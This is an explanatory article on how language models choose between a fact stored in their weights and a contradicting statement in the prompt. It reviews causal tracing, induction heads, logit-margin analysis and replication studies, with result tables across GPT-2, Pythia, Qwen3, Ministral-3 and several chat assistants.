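# How language models choose between a remembered fact and a contradicting statement in the prompt

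## What happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned?

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every word that might come next. It learns to do this in training, by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large body of writing. It also learns facts this way, so a trained model will usually complete "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple".

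When a false statement comes first, the prompt (the text the model receives) reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Two completions make sense. "Apple" is true but doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to produce it from its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. "Google" is false, but the model can copy it from the prompt. Producing "Apple", the factual token, is called factual recall, and producing "Google", the counterfactual token, is called context copying.

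The prompt comes from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which traced both answers through the internals of two models. Neither answer is clearly an error, since "Redefine" can be read as an instruction to play along. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) points out that people want both behaviours at different times. Someone who corrects an outdated fact in the prompt wants the model to follow the prompt, while someone whose prompt contains planted falsehoods wants the model to stick to what it learned.

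Studies of this conflict started from two accounts, one of how models recall facts and one of how they copy from the prompt. Researchers had developed both using prompts without such a conflict.

### From text to scores

The model first splits its input into tokens. Common words are single tokens, and less common words are split into fragments ("Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea"). GPT-2, a 2019 model that became a standard subject of interpretability research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model then converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, the version with 117 million weights, each vector has 768 numbers.

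From there on the model keeps one vector per token position and passes it through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. A layer never replaces the vector, it only adds to it:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m^{l}$ is what its MLP block adds. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one component adds available to every later component unless something cancels it. Because the components' outputs are added together, researchers can work out how much each one contributed to the final score of "Apple" or of "Google". Most of the evidence on the conflict depends on being able to do this.

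Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head working at the final "by" can read from any earlier position in the prompt, and two separate sets of weights govern what it does. One set determines where the head reads. It turns the vector at the current position into a "query" and the vector at each available position into a "key", and the better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight on that position. The weights over all positions sum to 1. The other set determines what the head writes once it has read something. In symbols, the output at position $i$ is

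$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn what the head reads into what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves are separable. Knowing that a head reads from "Google" therefore says nothing yet about whether it makes "Google" more likely. In the one-layer toy model they examined, 10 of 12 heads seemed mainly to copy, raising the score of whatever token they read. But they also saw hints, in other models, of heads that read something and write its negative.

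An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. Many researchers think of it as a lookup table, in which a pattern in the input (such as a person's name) retrieves an associated output (what the model has learned about that person). Since MLP blocks cannot move information between positions, anything about the iPhone or Google that affects the prediction must reach the final "by" through attention heads.

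After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. These fixed vectors form the unembedding matrix. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit. To get probabilities, the model raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

### Recalling a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examines where a remembered fact comes from when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. It uses a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right completion is "Seattle". The first run is normal, and the researchers record every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which usually makes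 the model answer incorrectly. The third run repeats the noisy one, but at one chosen position and layer they restore the vector from the first run. If this brings back "Seattle", that vector carried information the model used to produce the answer.

The experiment covered 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-weight version. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest recovery at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name (such as "Needle"). Finding a strong effect this early, several words before the answer, was new, though an effect just before the output was expected. Most of the early effect came through MLP blocks. Restoring their outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

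In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector in a low layer but kept the MLP blocks above it, at the same position, at their noisy outputs. The restored vector then lost its effect, so the low layers seem to matter because the middle MLP blocks use their output. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the tracing on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and found a similar structure. One difference was that the earliest attention layers had a strong effect, which they attributed to the model piecing together multi-token names.

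This method may not locate a fact precisely. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, since restoring one alone may do little, so a peak on the plot marks a group of layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) includes a Space Needle trace that restores ten layers at a time, after noise had cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The paper also reports that editing weights outside the location found by tracing can change a stored fact. Tracing identifies vectors that carry a fact during one computation, which may not show where the fact is stored in the weights.

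In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the fact reaches the last token. They took about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", keeping only those that the model completed correctly. They identified a sequence of three steps.

The first is enrichment, in which the vector at the subject's last token gathers information related to the subject over successive layers. Geva and colleagues observed this by checking which vocabulary words the vector would make most likely if the model stopped at a given layer. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 words, leaving out common words, occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rises to nearly half in the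 upper layers. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks at that position to zero reduced it by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token. Geva and colleagues tested this with attention knockout, which stops the last position from attending to chosen positions over a window of layers. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent. The drop was largest when they blocked layers earlier than those where the subject matters.

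The model extracts the answer only after it has enriched the subject's representation. In the middle and upper layers, the last position reads from the enriched subject, and cutting that link lowers the probability of the model's answer by up to 60 per cent. The link appears to carry the answer itself. For 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the attention output of at least one layer, read as vocabulary words, had the model's final answer in first place, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP outputs. The attention heads had to select the right attribute over hundreds of other candidates, because it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector at that point. In roughly 30 per cent of these extraction events, the pairing of subject and attribute could be read from the weights of a single head.

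On this account, early MLP blocks in the iPhone example would add associations, including "Apple", to the vector at "iPhone". The vector at the final "by" would come to encode that the next word should be a developer. Attention heads in the upper layers would then read from the vector at "iPhone" and write "Apple" to the vector at "by".

The two papers disagree about where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues place storage in the middle MLP blocks and attribute copying to attention, while Geva and colleagues find storage spread over the early MLP blocks and partly in the attention heads. Extraction by attention also doesn't account for all recall, since nearly a third of the prompts showed no such event. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) describes the correct answer as the sum of several partial contributions, none of which need be enough alone. Later work on conflicting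 prompts took mainly the outline from this literature: MLP blocks act at the subject, then heads promote the true attribute at the end.

### Copying from the prompt

The account of copying comes from much smaller models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with two layers and no MLP blocks, and found attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, these heads raise the score of B. The researchers named them induction heads, after the inference that what followed A once will follow it again.

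The trick takes two heads in different layers. In the iPhone prompt it would go as follows.

1. A head in an earlier layer reads, at every position, from the position just before. At "Google" it therefore writes a note to the effect that the preceding token was "by".
2. At the final "by", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose note matches the current token. "Google" carries the note "preceded by *by*", so the head puts its attention there.
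3. The induction head then raises the logit of the token it is reading, which is "Google".

This procedure doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it works even on random tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this to define induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. When a random sequence repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The researchers chose this behavioural definition because tracing the two-head circuit through the weights of a large model with MLP blocks is much harder.

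"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes the larger claim that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to use its prompt. The study examined 34 models over the course of training and removed heads more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads made earlier text much less useful to the model, which the paper describes as strong causal evidence. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. For example, induction heads appear during the same short stretch of training in which the ability to use the prompt jumps. The paper acknowledges this limitation, which matters here because the studies of conflicting prompts use models with many more than two layers.

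How well the induction account fits also depends on the wording of the prompt. In the "Redefine" format, the sentence repeats word for word up to the answer, which is the ideal case for induction. Yu and colleagues instead used a false statement ("The capital of Poland is London."), then a question, then "A:". The last token is a colon, whereas "London" follows "is", so the literal induction rule would not lead to "London". A model that answers "London" must be using a looser match. Olsson and colleagues proposed a fuzzy version of induction, in which a head matches similar tokens, but the simple two-head explanation describes the literal version.

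Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, that models copy text by two routes. Some heads copy token by token, while concept-level induction heads attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Ortu and colleagues kept only facts whose answers are a single token, so both routes would presumably produce "Google" in their prompts.

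### What a difference between two scores leaves out

Suppose both routes have contributed to the prediction at the final "by". The numbers from here to the end of the table are invented. The true answer, "Apple", has a logit of 12, and the false one, "Google", has a logit of 14. A token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit, so "Google" is $e^{14-12} = e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "Apple". Then one more head, in a late layer, subtracts 3 from the logit of "Google", lowering it to 11. "Apple" is now $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as "Google", although its own logit has not changed.

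Another head could have produced the same reversal by adding 3 to "Apple". The logits would then be 15 and 14, again a difference of 1 and a factor of 2.7. Most studies of the conflict summarise a component by its logit margin, which is what it contributes to the counterfactual token minus what it contributes to the factual token. The margin is $-3 - 0 = -3$ for the head that pushes "Google" down and $0 - 3 = -3$ for the head that pushes "Apple" up. Both are therefore fact-favouring heads, meaning heads with a negative margin (copy-favouring heads have a positive one). But the head that pushes "Apple" up behaves like a store of facts, while the head that pushes "Google" down might have no information about the iPhone, and the margin alone doesn't show this difference.

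The difference matters in practice once a third word is a candidate. Suppose "Microsoft" has a logit of 12.5 and, for simplicity, ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

| | Apple | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the late head acts | 12 (10%) | 14 (74%) | 12.5 (16%) |
| Head subtracts 3 from "Google" | 12 (33%) | 11 (12%) | 12.5 (55%) |
| Head adds 3 to "Apple" | 15 (69%) | 14 (25%) | 12.5 (6%) |

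In the middle row "Apple" beats "Google" by the same factor as in the bottom row, but the model's most likely completion is "Microsoft". Lowering the probability of one wrong answer raises the probability of all the others, including other wrong ones. Whether researchers would notice this depends on how they score the answers. Ortu and colleagues compare the probability of the factual token with that of the counterfactual token, so they would count the middle row as a success for the fact. Yu and colleagues let the model write a sentence and check which city appears in it. One of the two expected cities appeared at least 80 per cent of the time, with the exact share depending on the model's size, so up to 20 per cent of the sentences could contain neither.

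Describing a head as raising or lowering a word's logit requires a baseline, because adding the same amount to all 50,000 logits changes no probability. A head that subtracts 3 from the logit for "Google" has the same effect on the output probabilities as one that adds 3 to every other logit. The usual baseline is the average over the vocabulary, and Chughtai and colleagues centre their logits on that mean in their own analysis. They also criticise measuring only the difference between two words' logits, because this hides any effect the two words share. A component that raises the names of all technology companies may be why the model answers with a company at all, but it raises "Apple" and "Google" alike, so its contribution to the difference between them is near zero.

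### Reading components and interfering with them

Researchers mainly use logit inspection to find out what a head contributes to "Google". They take a vector from inside the model and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final output, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They can do this with the residual stream after a given layer to see which word the model would favour if it stopped there, a method called the logit lens. They can also do it with the output of one head to see which words' scores that head directly raises or lowers. This second use works because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, and it is exact up to a rescaling that the model applies before computing its logits.

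The logit lens is less reliable in early layers. The unembedding matrix fits the vectors of the last layer, and earlier layers may represent "Apple" differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method works reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on several other model families. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top word in more than half the layers was often the token the model had read last. The method also systematically gives some words more probability than the model's final output does. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias at around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. To address these problems, they developed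 the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer so that its prediction matches the final output as closely as possible.

So a low score for "Apple" in layer 3 is poor evidence that the fact is absent there. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects their own enrichment curve, but respond that the curve keeps rising into the last layers, where the reading is more reliable.

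Logit inspection of single components also misses indirect effects. The head that writes "preceded by *by*" at the position of "Google" does not directly affect the logits at the final "by", so it would score about zero, but the induction head could not find its target without it. Detecting such contributions requires intervening on the model and observing what changes.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest way is to set it to zero, as Geva and colleagues did with the MLP blocks. Attention knockout is more targeted, removing one link between positions and leaving the rest of the head intact. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, because if a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may have come to depend on that constant. Zeroing the head then does damage unrelated to the choice between Apple and Google. Replacing the output with its average over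 many prompts avoids this problem. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, since removing one of two heads that do the same job may change little.

Boosting goes the opposite way and multiplies a contribution by a factor above 1. Yu and colleagues scale everything a head reads (they also use factors below 1 and negative ones, which weaken the head or reverse it). Ortu and colleagues single out one attention weight, that from the final position to the counterfactual token, and multiply it by $\alpha$:

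$$A_{ij} \leftarrow \alpha \cdot A_{ij}$$

Multiplying the attention weight by $\alpha$ after the model has normalised the weights leaves the others unchanged, so the total is no longer 1. If the head had been lowering the logit of "Google" by 1 through that link, then with $\alpha = 5$ it lowers it by about 5, not counting any changes in later layers. Ablating a head tests whether the model depends on what the head normally does, while boosting it shows what happens when the head does far more of this than it ever did in training. Boosting a head can therefore change the answer a lot even if the head contributes only modestly to the ordinary answer.

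## Which answer wins, and what shifts the odds?

Unmodified GPT-2 small nearly always copies the prompt's statement. In about 96 per cent of the "Redefine" prompts that Ortu and colleagues gave it, the counterfactual token was more probable than the factual one. Pythia-6.9B favours the fact in about 30 per cent of cases. Yu and colleagues asked a smaller relative, Pythia-1.4b, for capital cities after a false statement, and it named the true capital 43 per cent of the time and the false one 26 per cent. Some of this spread comes from the models and some from the prompts, which differ a good deal between the two studies.

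### Two test sets and an audit

Yu and colleagues took 248 countries and their capitals, plus six alternative names, and paired the countries with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Poland appears with London, Beijing and every other wrong capital, so they could separate the effect of the country from the effect of the false city. The drawback is that every prompt asks for the same kind of fact in the same words.

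Ortu and colleagues used CounterFact, a collection of nearly 22,000 statements that Meng and colleagues had published with their tracing experiments. Each statement has a true completion and a plausible false one, such as "Germany" and "Belgium" for "Wallmerod, a town in". Ortu and colleagues sampled 10,000 statements for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B, so the 4 per cent and the 30 per cent do not come from the same prompts. They report keeping only statements that the model being tested completes truthfully when no falsehood comes first.

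That last condition matters because a model can't override a fact it would not have given anyway. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that the condition often fails. Without the falsehood, the fact was the model's top answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. For Pythia-6.9B the number was 9,137.

Dotsinski and colleagues then pooled the two sets and filtered them again, this time also dropping prompts where the model answered with a third word. GPT-2 small gave the fact in 304 of the remaining 6,098 prompts, or 5 per cent. So the error makes the original set a poor sample of facts that GPT-2 knows, but it hardly changes the base rate.

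The capitals figures of 43 and 26 per cent add up to 69 per cent, but Yu and colleagues give 80 per cent or more for the two cities together. A replication by Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), *Memory vs. Context?*, roughly supports the 43 per cent figure. They rebuilt the test with 47,299 prompts and ran it on 31 models. Pythia-1.4b named the true capital in about 39 per cent of cases, and GPT-2 small did so in about 5 per cent.

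### Familiar countries, familiar cities

Yu and colleagues examined which facts a model still recalls when the prompt contradicts them. They counted how often each country and city occurs in the Pile, the 210 million documents that make up Pythia's training text, and sorted the prompts into ten groups by these counts. The more often a country occurs, the more often the model names its true capital, as one would expect if repetition in training strengthens a memory.

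The false city's frequency in the training text also matters. Models copy a rare city such as Palikir more readily than a common one such as Beijing, whichever country the prompt is about. Perhaps the model already associates Beijing so strongly with China that a sentence placing it elsewhere has less influence, but the counts alone can't show whether this is the reason. Yu and colleagues also saw both effects in GPT-2, using the Pile as a stand-in for its unpublished training text.

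Fouilhé and colleagues tested the country effect with a cruder measure, how often each country's name appears in a general mix of web pages, Wikipedia and news. For Pythia-1.4b, the share of answers giving the true capital rose from 11 per cent for the tenth of countries named least often to 67 per cent for the tenth named most often. They counted a model as supporting the original finding if the correlation was at least 0.3 and the gap between the extreme groups was at least 5 percentage points. Of the 31 models, 17 met both criteria.

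Several of the larger Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, show no clear effect of frequency. Qwen3-14B names the true capital so rarely (about 1 per cent of the time) that frequency has little room to change the rate. But Qwen3-32B names it about 12 per cent of the time and the 14-billion-weight base model about 28 per cent, and neither rate varies much across the ten groups.

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. Qwen3 was reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so it may have stored facts about even rarely mentioned countries well enough that frequency no longer matters. Alternatively, the frequency measure may not match Qwen3's training text. Neither explanation is quite enough alone, because Qwen3-Base-4B was reportedly trained on the same amount of text and shows one of the steepest effects, from 2 per cent to 66 per cent. An explanation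 that combines plentiful data with enough weights to store it would fit the pattern better.

Ortu and colleagues studied another property of the false word, its similarity to the true one. They measured it with Word2Vec, an older program that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts, and split their prompts by similarity into ten groups of 1,000. The fact won more often when the two words were more alike, in every model they tried. For Pythia-6.9B, it won close to 45 per cent of the time in the most similar group.

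They describe these cases as the model getting confused, which assumes that "Redefine" is an order to accept the falsehood. It is unclear how much similarity itself contributes. Pairs of company names probably have different Word2Vec similarity scores from pairs of languages, so the ten groups may contain different kinds of fact, and some kinds may be easier to recall.

### Do larger models cling to what they learned?

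Both early studies found that larger models answer from memory more often. Yu and colleagues tested models with up to 2.8 billion weights and found that this shift appeared first for the most common countries, then for rarer ones as the models grew.

Fouilhé and colleagues extended the tests to Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights and to two newer families, Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. Both newer families include base models, which have only learned to continue text, and post-trained models, which have been trained further to act as assistants. The table shows the share of prompts about capitals on which each model named the true capital, averaged over the ten frequency groups.

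| Family | True capital named, by model size |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | small 5%, medium 7%, large 13%, XL 31% |
| Pythia | 160M 3%, 410M 10%, 1B 15%, 1.4B 39%, 2.8B 64%, 6.9B 34%, 12B 44% |
| Qwen3, base | 0.6B 14%, 1.7B 13%, 4B 21%, 8B 23%, 14B 28% |
| Qwen3, post-trained | 0.6B 3%, 1.7B 4%, 4B 12%, 8B 29%, 14B 1%, 32B 12% |
| Ministral-3, base | 3B 30%, 8B 43%, 14B 67% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | 3B 87%, 8B 88%, 14B 89% |
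| Ministral-3 Reasoning | 3B 8%, 8B 30%, 14B 60% |

Most rows rise from left to right, but the Pythia row peaks at 2.8 billion weights, the largest Pythia model Yu and colleagues tested, and then drops by almost half. The scoring method doesn't seem to explain the drop. When Fouilhé and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two cities instead of reading the generated text, Pythia-2.8b gave the false city the higher probability in 29 per cent of cases, Pythia-6.9b in 54 per cent and Pythia-12b in 51 per cent.

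Across all 31 models, the rank correlation between size and how often a model names the true capital when the prompt contradicts it is 0.48 (1 would mean that every larger model does so more often). The correlation is higher for other kinds of fact, such as the sport an athlete plays (0.80) and the author of a book (0.81). These higher figures partly reflect that larger models recall more of the facts even without a contradiction. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion weights recalled none of the book authors when the prompt contained no falsehood, so they could hardly have named them when it did.

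Capitals and official languages make a fairer test, because models with 1.4 billion or more weights recall at least 85 per cent of them. These two kinds of fact also have the weakest correlations, 0.48 and 0.43. Model size probably still matters once a model knows the facts, but its effect is smaller than it appears in the pooled numbers.

Post-training can easily outweigh it. It raises the smallest Ministral-3 from 30 per cent to 87 in the Instruct version, but lowers it to 8 in the Reasoning version. It lowers Qwen3-14B from 28 per cent to 1. But Fouilhé and colleagues fed every model plain text, without the formatting that assistants normally receive, and let it write only ten tokens. This keeps the comparison even, but it tests the post-trained models in a setting they were not made for and leaves the reasoning models no room to reason.

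Results on the "Redefine" prompts are another reason to be cautious about the effect of size. Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer and slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B, gave the fact in only 15 per cent of the prompts that Dotsinski and colleagues filtered for that model.

### Small changes of wording

"Redefine" is an odd word to put before a false statement, and Ortu and colleagues did not test alternatives. Dotsinski and colleagues swapped it for five other words on GPT-2 small and kept the rest of each prompt the same. The factual share was 6.4 per cent with "Assess", 6.3 with "Validate", 5.0 with the original "Redefine", 4.3 with "Verify", 3.4 with "Fact Check" and 1.9 with "Review".

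They suggest that "Assess" and "Validate" hint at doubt, while "Review" and "Fact Check" often introduce articles that report evidence for a claim. That is a guess after the fact, and "Verify" doesn't fit it well, because it hints at doubt as much as "Validate" but still scores below "Redefine". Copying still wins at least 93 per cent of the time with all six.

Sentence structure matters much more. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, rewrote the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts using three patterns: the plain "iPhone was developed by Google," "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google," and "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by Google." They tested all nine combinations of a pattern for the false statement and a pattern for the sentence the model has to complete. The table shows how many of the 10,000 prompts the unmodified model completed with the fact.

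| Pattern of the false statement | Completing the plain pattern | Completing "Consider" | Completing "Many people know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 412 | 603 | 749 |
| "Consider" | 2,186 | 45 | 259 |
| "Many people know" | 1,928 | 761 | 10 |

The model gives the remembered fact least often when the falsehood and the sentence to be completed follow the same pattern. In the first column, the model completes the same plain sentence each time, and changing only the pattern of the falsehood before it raises the number of factual answers from 412 to about 2,000.

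This fits the idea that GPT-2 copies because it is continuing a repeated passage. But the literal induction rule can't explain the differences. In the iPhone example, "by" comes right before "Google" in all nine combinations, so an induction head would find its target every time. GPT-2 seems more likely to copy when the stretch of repeated text is longer. Even "It was developed by" leads to less copying when a different introduction comes before it.

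Dotsinski and colleagues went further and turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", followed by "Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the fact in 2,158 of 4,329 prompts, or 49.8 per cent, up from 5 per cent. Boosting two attention heads has roughly the same effect on the original prompts.

The jump probably overstates the effect of wording, because the prompts changed as well. Dotsinski and colleagues added new statements from CounterFact and removed every question that GPT-2 could not answer truthfully on its own. Also, in 62.3 per cent of the original GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite", so a model may be able to copy the answer from the question.

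Ending the prompt with a question evidently isn't enough to make a model give the remembered fact. The prompts in the capitals test also end in a question, yet GPT-2 small names the true capital only about 5 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that the model can recall few capitals when prompted this way. Another is that the question about Poland repeats the words "the capital of Poland" from the false statement, while the question about the iPhone rearranges the sentence.

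In some newer models the question form has the opposite effect. Fouilhé and colleagues tried five endings on 2,000 prompts about capitals. With the usual question, the post-trained Qwen3-14B never chose the true capital. It chose the true capital 71 per cent of the time when the prompt ended in "The capital of Poland is", repeating the false sentence word for word, and 95 per cent of the time with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For GPT-2 the best and worst endings differed by at most 16 points. Exact repetition makes GPT-2 small copy almost every time, but it clearly does not have that effect on Qwen3-14B.

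Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the false statement to "The capital of Poland is not London." Adding "not" barely changed how often Pythia-160m preferred London, from 96 per cent of cases to 97, but it cut Pythia-12b's rate from 51 per cent to 9. The smallest model seems to respond to the word "London" and hardly at all to the meaning of the sentence. The larger ones do use the negation, but they are still easily misled. When the falsehood was stated twice instead of once, every Pythia model copied it in 85 to 97 per cent of cases.

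Adding other text to the prompt had less predictable effects. Placing 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised copying by Pythia-2.8b from 29 to 93 per cent. With the same passage before the false statement, copying was 41 per cent. If recent text simply had more influence, copying should have been higher when the false statement came right before the question. The effect also doesn't carry over to other model families, and in Ministral-3 Base 3B the passage reduced copying by 39 percentage points. A fluent passage elaborating the false claim had a more consistent effect, increasing copying in all 31 models.

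### Chat assistants

Most people use post-trained systems, which receive the false statement as part of a conversation. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five of these systems on 450 questions from PopQA, a question set mostly about creative works (who directed a film, who wrote a book). The sample had 150 questions each on obscure, moderately known and well-known subjects, based on how many people look them up on Wikipedia.

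In the simplest condition, the model saw a false statement and then the question, much as in the capitals test. In another, it first answered the question unaided, then received a message saying that a new source disagreed, followed by the false statement and the question again. A third experiment used 100 of the questions and added an instruction to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

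| Model | Statement alone, well-known facts | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

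When the prompt contains only the contradicting statement, four of the five models accept it almost every time, even about well-known subjects. The frequency effect that Yu and colleagues found barely shows in this case because the models so rarely resist. The effect reappears once the model has given its own answer, most strongly in Llama 4 Maverick and hardly at all in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Having the model actually give that answer in an earlier turn makes a difference. When Jeripity Venkata only told GPT-5.5, in a single message, what it had previously said, the model still adopted the false answer 98.2 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V3's low rates after its own answer are harder to interpret, because about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither the true nor the false answer.

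The instruction had the largest effect. All five models gave the false answer essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never gave it, so these two usually have their own answer available when they repeat the false one. Their copying looks more like compliance with what the user seems to want than a failure to recall the fact. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick follow the instruction to use their own knowledge much less reliably.

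The problem Dotsinski and colleagues found in the "Redefine" prompts also occurs here. Without a false statement in the prompt, the five models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly. Many of the false answers they took from the prompt therefore replaced a wrong answer or filled a gap in their knowledge, so the well-known facts are better evidence.

The false answers also vary in how believable they are. Jeripity Venkata drew them at random from answers to the same type of question, and one prompt named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Absurdities like this appeared in a minority of the cases where Llama 4 Maverick resisted the bare statement. In the "Redefine" prompts, by contrast, models gave up the fact most readily when the false word was least like the true one. A model that can detect that a claim is impossible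 may respond to an unlikely word quite differently from GPT-2.

Jeripity Venkata did not compare models of different sizes, so his results can't show how size affects the outcome within a family. But they make it hard to treat the early finding as a general rule. If reliance on memory simply grew with model size, GPT-5.5 should answer from memory about a well-known fact more often than Pythia-2.8b does about a capital. In the plain condition, GPT-5.5 answers from memory far less often.

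## Where inside the model is the outcome decided?

GPT-2 small prefers "Google" to "Apple" in nearly all prompts of the "Redefine" kind. To trace how this happens, Ortu and colleagues compared the support for the two words at different token positions and layers, then in attention and MLP blocks, and then in single attention heads. As a check, they used Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, compared with 144 heads in 12 layers for GPT-2 small. A pattern that appears in both models is probably not specific to one small network.

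Three replications followed in 2025. Dotsinski and colleagues fixed errors in the original code and used their own filtered prompts for both models. Campregher and colleagues reran the original experiments on both models with the original prompts. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues, 2025) covered only GPT-2. The three studies are not fully independent. ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, lists Maria Heuss as the last author of all three, and at least the first two adapted the code that Ortu and colleagues had published. The studies are good checks on the data and the code, but a weakness in the method could affect all of them.

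### Splitting the lead into contributions

With the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the logit margin of any vector $v$ inside the model is

$$\Delta_{\text{cofa}}(v) = (W_U v)_{\text{cofa}} - (W_U v)_{\text{fact}}$$

It is positive if $v$ favours "Google" and negative if $v$ favours "Apple". Multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so the margins add up in the same way as the outputs of the blocks do:

$$\Delta_{\text{cofa}}(x^{L}) = \Delta_{\text{cofa}}(x^{0}) + \sum_{l}\left[\Delta_{\text{cofa}}(a^{l}) + \Delta_{\text{cofa}}(m^{l})\right]$$

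Here $x^{L}$ is the vector at the final "by" after the last layer, and $x^{0}$ is the vector at the same position before the first layer. Since $x^{0}$ contains nothing about the iPhone or Google, any lead that depends on the rest of the prompt must come from the attention outputs $a^{l}$ and the MLP outputs $m^{l}$. The margin of an attention block is the sum of the margins of its heads. Ignoring constant terms and the rescaling before the output, this divides the final lead of "Google" among the components that produced it.

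Ortu and colleagues average these margins over all their prompts. GPT-2 copies its answer from the contradicting statement on most of them, so the averages mostly describe how copying happens and are less informative about the few prompts where the model gives the remembered fact.

### Where the two words first appear

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every token position after every layer to see where each word first appears. They call the position of the false word the attribute position.

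After the first attention block, the false word, "Google", has an average logit of 19.8 at the attribute position, and in most prompts it has the highest score in the whole vocabulary. This is not very informative, because the vector at that position starts out as the vector for "Google", and GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them. We would therefore expect the word to score high there before any real processing. It stays among the top 20 at that position for the first five layers and then drops to between 20th and 70th place.

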